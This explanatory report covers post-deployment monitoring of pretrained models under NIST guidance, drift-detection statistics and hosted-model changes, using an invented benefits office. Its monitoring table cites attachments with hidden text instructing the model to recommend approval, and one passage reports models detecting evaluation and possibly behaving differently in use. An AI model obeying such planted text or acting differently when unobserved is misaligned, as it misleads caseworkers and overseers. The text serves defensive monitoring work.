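# Monitoring a pretrained model after deployment as part of a larger AI system

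## The pretrained model as a monitored part of a larger system

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model that one organisation has trained, usually on a very large dataset, and that other organisations build into their own products. Most companies and public bodies lack the data, computing power or staff to train such a model from scratch, so they take a finished one, sometimes train it a little further on their own examples (fine-tuning), and write software around it.

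A large language model takes in text and returns text. Other software has to collect the input, choose what to send, check the output and show it to someone. The AI system consists of the model, its written instructions, the documents that the software looks up and adds to a request, any tools such as a calculator or a database search, the filters, the interface, and the people who act on the result. Monitoring after deployment means measuring this system while people rely on it. The pretrained model is hard to measure because the organisation that depends on it did not make it and often cannot inspect it or stop it from changing.

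Three organisations usually share the work. The model developer trained the model. The system supplier builds the AI system on top of it (EU law calls the supplier the system's provider). The deployer uses the system in its own work. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a bank that writes its own software around someone else's model is both supplier and deployer.

An invented benefits office, for example, receives 10,000 applications a week and uses a supplier's AI assistant to prepare them. The supplier's software extracts the text of the form and its attachments and looks up the benefit rules that seem to apply. It sends all of this, with standing instructions, to a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines and that customers reach through an interface (API). The model returns a recommendation to grant, refuse or ask for more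 evidence, with reasons. A caseworker sees this beside the application and decides. If the share of wrong recommendations rises by one percentage point, caseworkers see 100 more of them every week, and how many become wrong decisions depends on the caseworkers.

### MANAGE 3.2 and its five suggested actions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends monitoring pretrained models as part of the wider AI system in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's central chapter, groups the outcomes an organisation should aim for under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Outcome MANAGE 3.2 is that pretrained models used in development are "monitored as part of AI system regular monitoring and maintenance". It belongs to a group about third parties, so NIST treats the model much like bought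 data or software. A separate outcome, MEASURE 2.4, covers the behaviour of the system and its components in production.

NIST's online companion, the Playbook, adds explanations and suggestions. Its chapter on the Manage function, *Manage*, gives two reasons for singling out pretrained models. Using them makes bad outcomes harder to anticipate, and thin documentation makes the root cause of a failure harder to find. The chapter then suggests five actions.

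The first step is to list pretrained models in the organisation's inventory of AI systems. The benefits office probably has an entry for "the assistant" that doesn't mention the model it runs on. A useful entry would also name the model, its version, its developer and the other products that depend on it. If the office's translation tool runs on the same model, one fault could affect both tools on the same day, and without the inventory staff would be unlikely to connect the two problems.

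Next, NIST suggests processes to "independently and continually" monitor the model's performance and trustworthiness. "Independently" could mean without relying on the developer's own reports or separately from the rest of the system, and the office needs both. The supplier would assemble a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs to run again at intervals, such as 500 past applications with settled answers. Every week, it would send these directly to the model and compare the results with a baseline, the behaviour it measured at an agreed time such as the week of launch.

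The third action is to monitor the components connected to the model as well. For the assistant, this includes tracking how many scanned pages the text extraction returns blank, whether the rule lookup returns the current edition, and how often the filter blocks an answer.

The next step is remediation, which means identifying, documenting and fixing the risks that monitoring reveals. Suppose tests on the reference set show that the model recommends refusal whenever a payslip is in a foreign currency. Neither the office nor the supplier can change a hosted model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its output. But the supplier can add a currency tool and a line of instruction, and the office can send those applications to caseworkers without a recommendation until the fix is shown to work.

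The last action is to decommission models and components that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, the level of risk it has decided to accept. Under MANAGE 2.4, NIST recommends preparing for this with thresholds, backup arrangements and preserved records. Most of the expense is in this preparation. If the assistant saves ten minutes on each application, switching it off adds about 1,670 working hours a week, the work of some 45 full-time staff. Without those staff or a second model ready to take over, the office will be very reluctant to decommission the assistant, even though it has the right to.

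All five suggestions are sensible but loose. They don't specify a frequency, a threshold or which of the three organisations should do what. NIST states that the framework's actions are not a checklist, and a supplier that runs forty test cases a month could plausibly claim to follow MANAGE 3.2.

### The Generative AI Profile and the revision

NIST added nine actions under the same heading in its Generative AI Profile of July 2024, a supplement for systems that produce text, images or other content. Some involve documenting how the team adapted the model and what data and process went into training it. Others cover output and include content filters, human moderation, review of content that users report, and real-time analysis that alerts a person when output departs from the desired standard. The rest involve using techniques to explain the model's behaviour, getting advice from the organisation's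 boards or committees, and retiring or retraining models that perform outside defined limits.

Monitoring measures what the system does, whereas a content filter changes it. A customer of a hosted model can't use some explanation techniques because they need the model's weights. The customer also knows the training data only as far as the developer describes it, and relies on the developer to retrain the model.

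NIST notes that access to the model as it was before fine-tuning helps to separate the influence of the original weights from that of later changes. (The Profile calls this untuned model the "baseline", a different use of the term from the one above.) Suppose the supplier fine-tunes its model on past decisions and the assistant starts to recommend refusal for self-employed applicants. The supplier can run the same applications through the untuned model with everything else unchanged. If the pattern disappears, the fine-tuning is the likely cause. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be the original model or the instructions and documents that both runs shared.

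The Profile also broadens what counts as adaptation. The Playbook describes transfer learning, in which a team adapts an existing model to a different but related task, and gives examples such as image classification. The Profile includes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the request. MANAGE 3.2 therefore covers a system like the benefits assistant even if it involves no further training.

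On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for super intelligence, a term that has begun to replace "AI" in the agency's titles. The graphic that accompanies the draft still shows the four functions. The 2023 wording of MANAGE 3.2 still applies because the new version is only a draft, and NIST plans to update the Playbook only after the framework. Policies and contracts that cite MANAGE 3.2 should also give the framework version.

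### What counts as monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues), which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. "Post-deployment" is the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation. The report covers the system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out society-wide indicators such as economic trends. Its definition of monitoring is broad enough to include a single repeat of an old test in the week after launch.

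Seven of the eight authors worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the eighth worked at the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. They began with 23 papers and drafted categories, partly by asking three language models to classify the abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff (33 attendees), one for outside experts (26) and one for members of NIST's AI Consortium (157). These figures total 216, but the report elsewhere puts total participation at over 250. The literature review grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks, taken from notes rather than recordings, into the final six categories.

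| Category | What it measures, according to Rao and colleagues | Possible measurements in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Weekly score on the reference set; agreement with decisions that survive appeal |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Response time; failed requests; scans that yield no text |
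| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality and transparency of output | How often caseworkers override a recommendation; how long they look before accepting one |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attachments with hidden text that instructs the model to recommend approval |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Edition of the rules in each request; refusals that lack the required reasons |
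| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide downstream effects | Refusal rates by region, language and disability |

These placements are debatable, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A rising override rate measures what caseworkers do, but it may be the earliest evidence that the model has become worse. Refusal rates by disability belong under compliance wherever discrimination law applies. Household debt in the district would fall outside the definition, even if the assistant's refusals were increasing that debt.

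The six categories are evidence of what practitioners and researchers talk about. Nobody tested whether an organisation that covers all six catches more failures than one that covers two. The categories can still help a team notice what it isn't monitoring. Software teams tend to have response times and failed requests on a dashboard already, but monitoring the functionality category depends on ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome for each case, which many workshop participants said they lacked. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, which took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature they collected. Security took up a larger share of the literature.

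### Evaluation, audit and incident reports

Since the definition of monitoring includes evaluation, monitoring differs from pre-deployment evaluation only in timing and conditions. The supplier can run the same 500 applications before launch, to help decide whether to launch, and every week afterwards, to check whether the results have changed. But the earlier run cannot show how the model behaves in live use. Rao and colleagues note that pre-deployment tests mostly take place in controlled environments, that a model can give different outputs for the same input, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. NIST adds in the Generative AI Profile that passing a professional licensing exam does not guarantee reliable work in that profession. Designing a good evaluation is a large subject in itself, and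 NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published for comment in August, starts from the observation that methods differ a great deal between applications.

An audit is harder to separate from monitoring. Someone at one of the workshops asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?", and Rao and colleagues list it among the open questions. A workable answer is that the people who run a system monitor it as part of running it, whereas an auditor from outside that team periodically examines whether the organisation does what it should, including its monitoring. Regulators already make roughly this distinction. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), has a framework for bank examiners with separate components for performance monitoring, for testing, for internal audit and independent challenge, and for vendor risk.

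Incident reporting starts from an event, while monitoring goes on whether or not anything has happened. Under the definition NIST uses, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Monitoring may produce a harm signal, an observation that makes it more likely that people are being harmed. Someone then has to decide whether this amounts to an incident, and it is unsettled who that should be. After a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as future work.

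### A sound model in a failing system

These distinctions are harder to apply when a model passes every test but the system around it goes wrong. Suppose that on 1 April the income limit for a benefit rises from 1,200 to 1,300 a month, but nobody updates the supplier's store of rules. For every application, the software looks up the old limit and sends it to the model, which applies it correctly. The model therefore recommends refusing an applicant who earns 1,250 a month.

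The weekly reference set does not reveal the problem. It is designed to test the model, so each test case includes its own copy of the rules, and the expected answer follows from that copy. The score on 8 April is the same as on 25 March, and response times are normal. Meanwhile, if 3% of applicants earn between the two limits, the assistant makes 300 wrong recommendations a week, each with a quotation from the outdated rule. A caseworker who checks the reasoning against that quotation will find it sound.

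A whole-system test, which sends applications through the entire chain, should do better at catching the fault, but only if someone has updated its expected answers. The correct answer for the same application changed on 1 April (concept drift), so a test with March's answers would pass the faulty output as correct. A simple check that works is to compare the edition in the rule store, a connected component, with the edition in force. This is the third of the Playbook's suggestions, and an organisation that monitored only the model would have skipped it.

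The pre-deployment evaluation can't detect the problem because the store was correct in January. An audit in November would probably find it, but by then the system would have made about 9,000 wrong recommendations over some 30 weeks. An incident report could come sooner, but only after an applicant appealed and someone noticed that the case was one of many.

So model monitoring and system monitoring measure different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. But the distinction should not be used to assign blame. In another failure at the same office, a new model version writes longer explanations, and the caseworker's screen cuts them off after 600 characters, which removes a closing remark that the evidence is incomplete. The model's answers are as accurate as before, and the screen works as specified. The failure comes from the mismatch between them, so testing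 either one alone would miss it.

### How the model was obtained

How much of this an organisation can measure depends on how it gets the model. A supplier that uses a hosted model can see the requests it sends, the answers it receives, the delays and the errors, but not the weights, the numerical precision at which the model runs or the software that serves it. It can still use version pinning, which means requesting one dated version of the model instead of whichever is current. The supplier can then keep its own instructions and documents unchanged, run the reference set and make a fair comparison. However, pinning does not give the supplier control of the machines that run the model, and it lasts only as long as the developer keeps the old version available.

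Without a pinned model version, the supplier can take the same measurements, but they are harder to interpret. If the score in June is lower than the baseline from March, the supplier has to consider a model change along with every other explanation, and it may no longer be able to run the March version for comparison. Because the model can change without an announcement, the supplier also has to run the reference set regularly.

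An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, allows the most monitoring. The organization that holds the weights can compute a checksum, a short code derived from the whole file, to confirm that they have not changed. It can also rerun an old case under the original conditions, examine the model's internal activity, and compare tuned and untuned versions as the Generative AI Profile describes. However, it also becomes responsible for serving the model, which can introduce faults.

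A participant in the NIST workshops said, "Open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract." This is true for the developer, who can no longer observe a model once others hold copies. An organisation that runs its own copy is in nearly the opposite position, because nobody can change or withdraw the model without its knowledge. It loses this advantage if it rents the same model from a cloud company, because it is then in the same position as any other customer of a hosted model.

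A model inside a bought product is the hardest to measure. The buyer may not know which model it is, or that there is one. The buyer can send test cases through the product and count errors, overrides and complaints, but when these numbers worsen, it cannot tell whether the model or the user interface changed. Some of the practitioners Rao and colleagues heard from use commercial products with AI features, and they asked when it is useful to separate the AI from the overall product. The distinction hardly matters for a spelling checker, but the buyer of a product that recommends whether someone should receive a benefit can at least ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components. NIST mentions this among the ordinary purchasing controls that also suit generative AI.

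The benefits office is closer to this last position than its managers may think. Its supplier may have pinned the model to a dated version and may test it every Monday. But unless the supplier shares the version and the test results, the office just has a purchased product that contains a model, and its own evidence is limited to what its caseworkers and applicants experience.

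## Drift in the data: when cases or correct answers change

The benefits assistant can get worse even if nobody changes the model or the software, because the applications or the law can change. Let x be what the system receives about a case and y be the correct answer. P(x) describes how common each kind of case is, and P(y|x) describes how likely each answer is to be correct for a given case.

Data drift is a change in P(x), the distribution of inputs. Suppose a factory closes and several hundred of its former workers apply within a month. Most have redundancy payments, which earlier applicants rarely had. The assistant may handle these applications badly, but the rules haven't changed, so each form has the same correct answer it would have had before the closure.

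Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). For example, after the income limit rose on 1 April, the same form had a different correct answer.

The frequency of the outcomes, P(y), can also change. If an advice charity persuades more eligible people to apply, the share of applications that deserve a grant might rise from 50% to 60%. Statisticians call this label shift if applicants in each group, eligible and ineligible, still resemble earlier applicants in that group, so that P(x|y) stays the same.

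Real events often combine these changes. The factory closure, for example, would probably also raise the share of eligible applicants. Terminology varies between papers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls a change in P(x) "feature drift", while *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses "virtual drift" for changed inputs and "real drift" for changed answers.

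Measuring concept drift directly requires ground truth, and the office gets little of it. Appeals take months, many people wrongly refused a benefit never appeal, and people wrongly granted one have no reason to. Caseworkers decide within days, but they see the recommendation first, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was right. Lenders have a similar problem, since a bank that predicts defaults over 12 months has to wait 12 months to check its predictions (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

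Many teams watch the inputs because tracking errors requires ground truth. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, explains that tracking errors catches falls in performance, while comparing distributions works without ground truth but may flag shifts that don't affect performance.

### Measuring a shift, step by step

The team starts by choosing a baseline window, ideally one when the system worked acceptably and the correct answers are known. The benefits office could use its first eight weeks, or about 80,000 applications. If those weeks fall in winter, ordinary summer applications may look like drift. Comparing each month with the previous one reduces this problem but can miss slow change, because each month differs little from the one before.

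Next, the team converts each application into numbers it can compare. Income and household size are already numbers. For letters, the team can use an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The team has to use the same version of the embedding model for both windows, because a new version could change the numbers for every letter.

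A two-sample test then compares the baseline with, say, this week's applications. It estimates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. The team usually sets an alarm for p-values below 0.05.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks one numeric variable at a time. For every income, it compares the share of applicants at or below that income in the two samples, and it reports the largest gap. If 40% of the baseline applicants and 52% of this week's earn 900 or less, and no other income shows a wider gap, the result is 0.12. With 10,000 applications in each sample, a gap of about 0.02 is enough to trigger the alarm. With 200 in each, the threshold is about 0.14, so the same change would not trigger it.

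Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. MMD adds the average similarity within the old sample to the average within the new one, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new items. The result is close to zero if the samples come from the same distribution. To find the p-value, the program pools the items, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a result at least as large.

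A team can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and test it on cases it hasn't seen. If it does no better than guessing, it has found no difference. Analysts usually score it by the AUC, the probability that it rates a random new case as more likely to be new than a random old case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If the classifier does better than that, the fields it relied on can suggest what changed.

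Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). It sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share of the total:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the usual thresholds to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Under these thresholds, a bank takes no action if the value is below 0.1, investigates if it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild its model if it is higher. They call these thresholds arbitrary because Lewis did not tie them to a defined size of shift or allow for chance variation between samples.

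### A small index with a larger error rate

Suppose the office sorts applicants into three groups, and the mix changes as follows:

| Group | Old share | New share | Error rate | Contribution to PSI | Contribution to overall error, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50% | 40% | 2% | 0.022 | 1.0 → 0.8 points |
| Pensioners | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0 | 1.5 → 1.5 points |
| Self-employed | 20% | 30% | 20% | 0.041 | 4.0 → 6.0 points |
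| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.063 | 6.5% → 8.3% |

The index is well below 0.1, so under the usual rule no action is needed. Yet the assistant now makes 830 wrong recommendations a week instead of 650. The index doesn't reflect this increase because its formula contains no error rates. If the assistant's error rate were instead 20% for employees and 2% for the self-employed, the index would still be 0.063, but the overall error rate would fall from 11.9% to 10.1%.

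A significance test would easily catch the shift. If nothing has changed, the number of cases multiplied by the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. With three groups, the 5% alarm level is about 6, and here the product is about 630. But with 10,000 cases a week, a move of one percentage point from employees to the self-employed would also trigger the alarm more often than not, although it adds only 18 wrong recommendations. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss how differences too small to matter become statistically significant in large samples.

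It is more useful to ask, as Potgieter and colleagues propose, whether any group's share has moved by more than an agreed amount, such as five percentage points. In the example, two groups' shares have moved by ten points. If no share moves by more than five points and the error rate within each group stays the same, the overall error rate can't change by more than 0.05 × (2 + 5 + 20), or 1.35 percentage points.

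The index is prone to false alarms in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples of 50 borrowers in ten equal groups, with no change in the population, and the index reached 0.25 in about 24% of them. With 500 borrowers and a real shift that corresponds to an index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples. They count this as a missed alarm, which is debatable because even the traditional rule calls only for investigation at 0.1.

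Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found the same weakness in a simulation of daily monitoring. It used about 30,000 records with 14 fields from the Adult Income dataset, a standard test set. On each of 30 simulated days, five detectors compared a fresh batch with the reference data while nothing changed. The index, with an alarm level of 0.2, gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than 2 with batches of 200. Chance explains most of these alarms. Without any drift, the index averages roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of records, which is 0.18 for ten groups and 50 records. Among 14 fields, at least one is then very likely to pass 0.2. A large office would have this problem if it computed the index separately for a village with 50 applications, though not for its weekly total.

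Singh then shifted the age field by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90% of the days with drift, the classifier on up to 46%, and MMD with its default settings on almost none. A multivariate test can dilute a change in one field among many others. Some of the false-alarm figures are implausible. A single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 tests should give many more, but the reported average for Kolmogorov-Smirnov is below 0.5. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction, which makes the alarm level stricter to allow for the number of tests, substantially reduces false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it.

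### Large shifts that do no damage

Now suppose the office opens a web form, and the share of applications that arrive online rises from 30% to 70%. The index for the split between paper and online applications is 0.68, far above the level at which a bank might rebuild its model. If the assistant makes errors on 6.5% of applications in each channel, the overall error rate is still 6.5%.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built an extreme version of this case with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier represents an image as 1,024 numbers before its final layer. The team changed these numbers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. An MMD test on a compressed version of these numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while an MMD test on the outputs raised none. Both tests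 were correct, because the representation had changed and the outputs had not.

They also degraded the images in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise or lowering the contrast. The representation test raised an alarm in 97% of these cases and the output test in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability was the best predictor of a worse Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, but it predicted losses in AUC poorly. The best warning signal therefore depends on which measure of performance matters to the team. Both classifiers had fallen short of the quality threshold the team set in advance, and the degradations were artificial, but the main result also held on two better networks. The opposite failure appeared there too: the team changed the outputs in six ways that raised the Brier score, and the representation test missed all six.

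This is a reason to monitor outputs as well as inputs. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) had already criticised detectors that compare inputs without using the classifier.

### Detectors on real hospital data

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied the large natural shift caused by the COVID-19 pandemic. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after the disease reached a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The AUC of a classifier for 14 conditions hardly changed during the first wave, but a test that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the wave after a delay.

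When the researchers artificially varied the patient mix, detection depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images on each side of the comparison, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. A small clinic could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also depended on the type of patient, for reasons the researchers could not explain. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but the increase had to reach 30% for patients over 65. The stable AUC averages over all 14 conditions, so it can hide larger changes in individual ones. In experiments that changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions changed more.

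In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found shifts that did come with worse predictions. They simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their detector applied MMD to a model's outputs and needed no ground truth. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, which shows heart damage, but this caused no detectable shift. The detector did find a shift at another hospital, caused by doctors ordering two other blood tests less often. After those changes, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. The detector found no shift across the pandemic period as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

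*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector designed to ignore harmless shifts. It trains a model whose final layer can be sampled many times to give slightly different versions of the same classifier. On familiar data, these versions mostly agree with the main model. The detector records the highest rate of disagreement in each of many samples of old data, and raises an alarm when new data produce more disagreement than nearly all of those samples.

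One test of the detector used hospital records and a model trained on data from before 2018. The model's accuracy barely fell in later half-year periods, and the detector gave fewer alarms than the comparison methods. Another model, trained on adults aged 18 to 52, became much less accurate when older patients were added, and every method detected the drop. Small samples were a weakness here too. On a heart disease dataset with a known loss of accuracy, the detector found the loss in 38% of trials with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and these rates varied widely between runs.

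These studies don't support a fixed rule for estimating harm from a drift alarm. Kore and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm by collecting correct answers and testing the model again, which is more defensible than retraining it immediately.

### Why inputs and outputs can't reveal concept drift on their own

Two hypothetical benefits offices in different countries receive the same 10,000 applications. Both use the same assistant with the same stored rules, which set the income limit at 1,200, so its recommendations are identical. The legal limit is 1,200 in the first country but has just risen to 1,300 in the second. The assistant recommends refusing the 3% of applicants who earn between the two amounts and have no other reason to be refused. Those refusals are errors only in the second country, so if the assistant's error rate is 6.5% in the first, it is 9.5% in the second.

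A monitor that receives only applications and recommendations gets the same data in both offices, so it produces the same accuracy estimate for both, and at least one must be wrong. A larger sample or a better test wouldn't help. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) includes a general proof that nobody can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data changed.

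Unlabelled monitoring is still useful, because correct answers and inputs often change together. Once the new limit is public, more people who earn 1,250 will apply, and a test on incomes might detect the shift within weeks. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a detector without labels can find drift that involves the inputs, as in this mixed case, but not a change in the correct answers alone.

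The office can also use what it knows about the surrounding system. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring that draws on such knowledge, including marketing campaigns, software changes and seasonal patterns. For a benefits office, the most useful fact of this kind is the date a new rule takes effect. A lender rarely has such a date, since nobody announces when a given income will stop indicating reliable repayment.

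### Estimating accuracy under an assumption

If the mix of cases has changed but P(y|x) has not, which is called covariate shift, the office can reweight its old labelled cases to match the new mix. This method is called importance weighting. The worked example above used it to get 8.3%, by combining old error rates with new shares. The method needs old cases that resemble the new ones. If no earlier applicant had a redundancy payment, the office has no relevant cases to reweight, and its estimate for the factory workers is a guess.

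Under label shift, the assistant's own outputs are enough to estimate its new error rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that it can recommend only a grant or a refusal. At baseline, it recommended a grant for 95% of the people who deserved one and 8% of the others. This week it recommends a grant for 60.2% of all applicants. If q is the share who deserve a grant, then 0.95q + 0.08(1 − q) = 0.602, so q is 60%. The error rate was 6.5% when half of applicants deserved a grant, and it is 6.2% now that 60% do.

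This works only if the assistant's inputs for each kind of applicant still look the same as before. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) tests this assumption, called label shift, in a simulation with five outcomes. When it held, the 90% confidence regions for the changed frequencies contained the true values at least 90% of the time. When the cases within each outcome were 20% more spread out than before, the regions from small and moderate samples were still wide enough to mask the error. With larger samples, the regions shrank around the wrong values and contained the true ones less often. So if the assumption is false, more data can make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

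Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data* proposes setting a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the known accuracy on those cases. If the assistant was right on 93.5% of baseline cases, the threshold is the confidence level that 93.5% of them exceeded. If only 90% of this week's cases exceed it, the method estimates 90% accuracy. This assumes that confidence is still related to correctness in the same way. The method would give the same estimate for both of the imaginary offices.

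A shift may also come from the way the data was recorded. The average income on the office's forms could fall because the factory closed or because the scanner software has started to read blank fields as zero. Leest and colleagues show how much this matters with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They either increased the share of less active users, or set the activity data of a random half of users to zero, as a failed link between two database tables might do, or did both. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, in three ways. Optimal transport, one of the three, assumes that the records changed while the correct answers stayed the same. These are the average errors over 30 draws:

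| What really changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of activity records became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was very good when its assumption held. When it didn't, or when both changes happened together, the method was worse than assuming that the old score still applied. Leest and colleagues propose recording what goes wrong in the data pipeline, reproducing it on old labelled cases, and adjusting for the change in population separately. This generally improved the estimates, but it depends on someone having noticed the fault.

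### What a small labelled sample adds

A few hundred cases with known answers can distinguish the two imaginary offices. If reviewers who know the current law check a random sample of April's applications, they will find more errors in the office where the limit is 1,300. They should decide each case before they see the recommendation, because otherwise it could influence their answers, as it could the caseworkers' decisions.

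The office can estimate the error rate more precisely by combining the sample with an automatic check of every application, which is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. Suppose an automatic checker marks 5% of the week's 10,000 recommendations as wrong. Reviewers examine a random 400 of them and find 32 errors, or 8%, while the checker marks 22 of the same 400, or 5.5%. The checker's error rate is therefore 2.5 percentage points too low in this sample, and the corrected estimate for the whole week is 5% plus 2.5 points, or 7.5%.

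If the checker and the reviewers disagree on 20 of the 400 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the reviewers' sample alone. The estimate is valid even if the checker is inaccurate, because the reviewers' sample corrects the checker's average error, but a bad checker makes the margin wider. A margin of 2.2 points is still too wide to distinguish 8.3% from 6.5% in a single week, so the office would have to check more cases or combine several weeks.

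The sample has to represent the population. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of people in richer areas, who may be more likely to have a recorded diagnosis because they can get to medical appointments. It corrects for this by estimating each person's chance of having a label and giving more weight to people who were unlikely to have one. An office that relies on appeals for its labels has a harder problem. Weighting might correct for a low rate of appeals among people who speak another language, but it can't replace cases that are missing entirely, and people who were wrongly granted a benefit almost never appeal.

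Old labels from other districts or years can also help, but less than they seem to. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) simulates several populations in which a proxy stands in for the true outcome. Weighting can in principle correct the proxy when only the mix of people differs between populations, but some bias remains when the relation between proxy and outcome also differs. The method treats this remaining bias as random and widens the margin of error to allow for it. In the simulations, this kept the margins about as reliable as intended over a range of drift sizes. If the office used this method, it would report a less precise error rate whenever it relied on labels from before a rule change.

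### Open-ended answers from a general model

Most of these methods were made for classifiers, which choose from a short list of answers. The office can apply the methods to the assistant's recommendation, which is the same kind of choice. The written reasons are harder to monitor because many paragraphs can be correct for the same application. For these, y is a judgement of whether a paragraph is acceptable, and the office needs written criteria, such as whether the paragraph cites the current rule and states the applicant's income correctly. If reviewers start to apply the criteria more strictly, the result will look like concept drift.

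A classifier's training data is a natural baseline, but for a general language model the weeks after launch are a better one. A customer usually can't see what the model was trained on, and comparing benefit applications with a huge collection of text would be of little use anyway. Since the model can answer the same request differently each time, the office has to compare the spread of answers over many cases or repeated runs. If the answers to unchanged requests shift as a group, a model change becomes a more likely explanation than data drift.

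The office also cannot use several of the better detectors. The method of Nguyen and colleagues requires training a new final layer on the network's internal features, but a hosted model normally returns only text, sometimes with probabilities for individual words. The office could prompt the model for a confidence rating, but would first have to check on its own labelled cases whether high ratings go with correct answers.

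Drift tests on text embeddings can raise false alarms when only the wording changes. If applicants start using chatbots to write their letters, the style and vocabulary may change within months while incomes and entitlements stay the same. A test on the facts extracted from the letters would be less sensitive to this than a test on the full text.

For a system that looks up documents, whether a new law counts as concept drift also depends on what x includes. If x is only the application, a higher income limit changes the correct answer for the same x. But the model receives the rules along with the application. If the supplier updates the rule store, the request changes too, and the model can give the new correct answer without retraining. If the supplier doesn't, the request is the same as in March but its correct answer is different, and no test on requests and answers can detect that change.

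There is little evidence about drift in such systems. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the open challenges, and they think monitoring tools for traditional machine learning cover only a small part of what more advanced systems need. A second language model could grade the assistant's reasons in place of human reviewers, with a random sample of human judgements to correct it. Without that sample, the grader can repeat the assistant's mistakes. If it gets its rules from the same outdated store as the assistant, it will approve every wrong refusal.

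## Changes to a hosted model and how a customer can detect them

A hosted model can change while the applications and the law stay the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to such changes by giving the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. In one test, the model had to reason step by step and decide whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June in the first version of the paper, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

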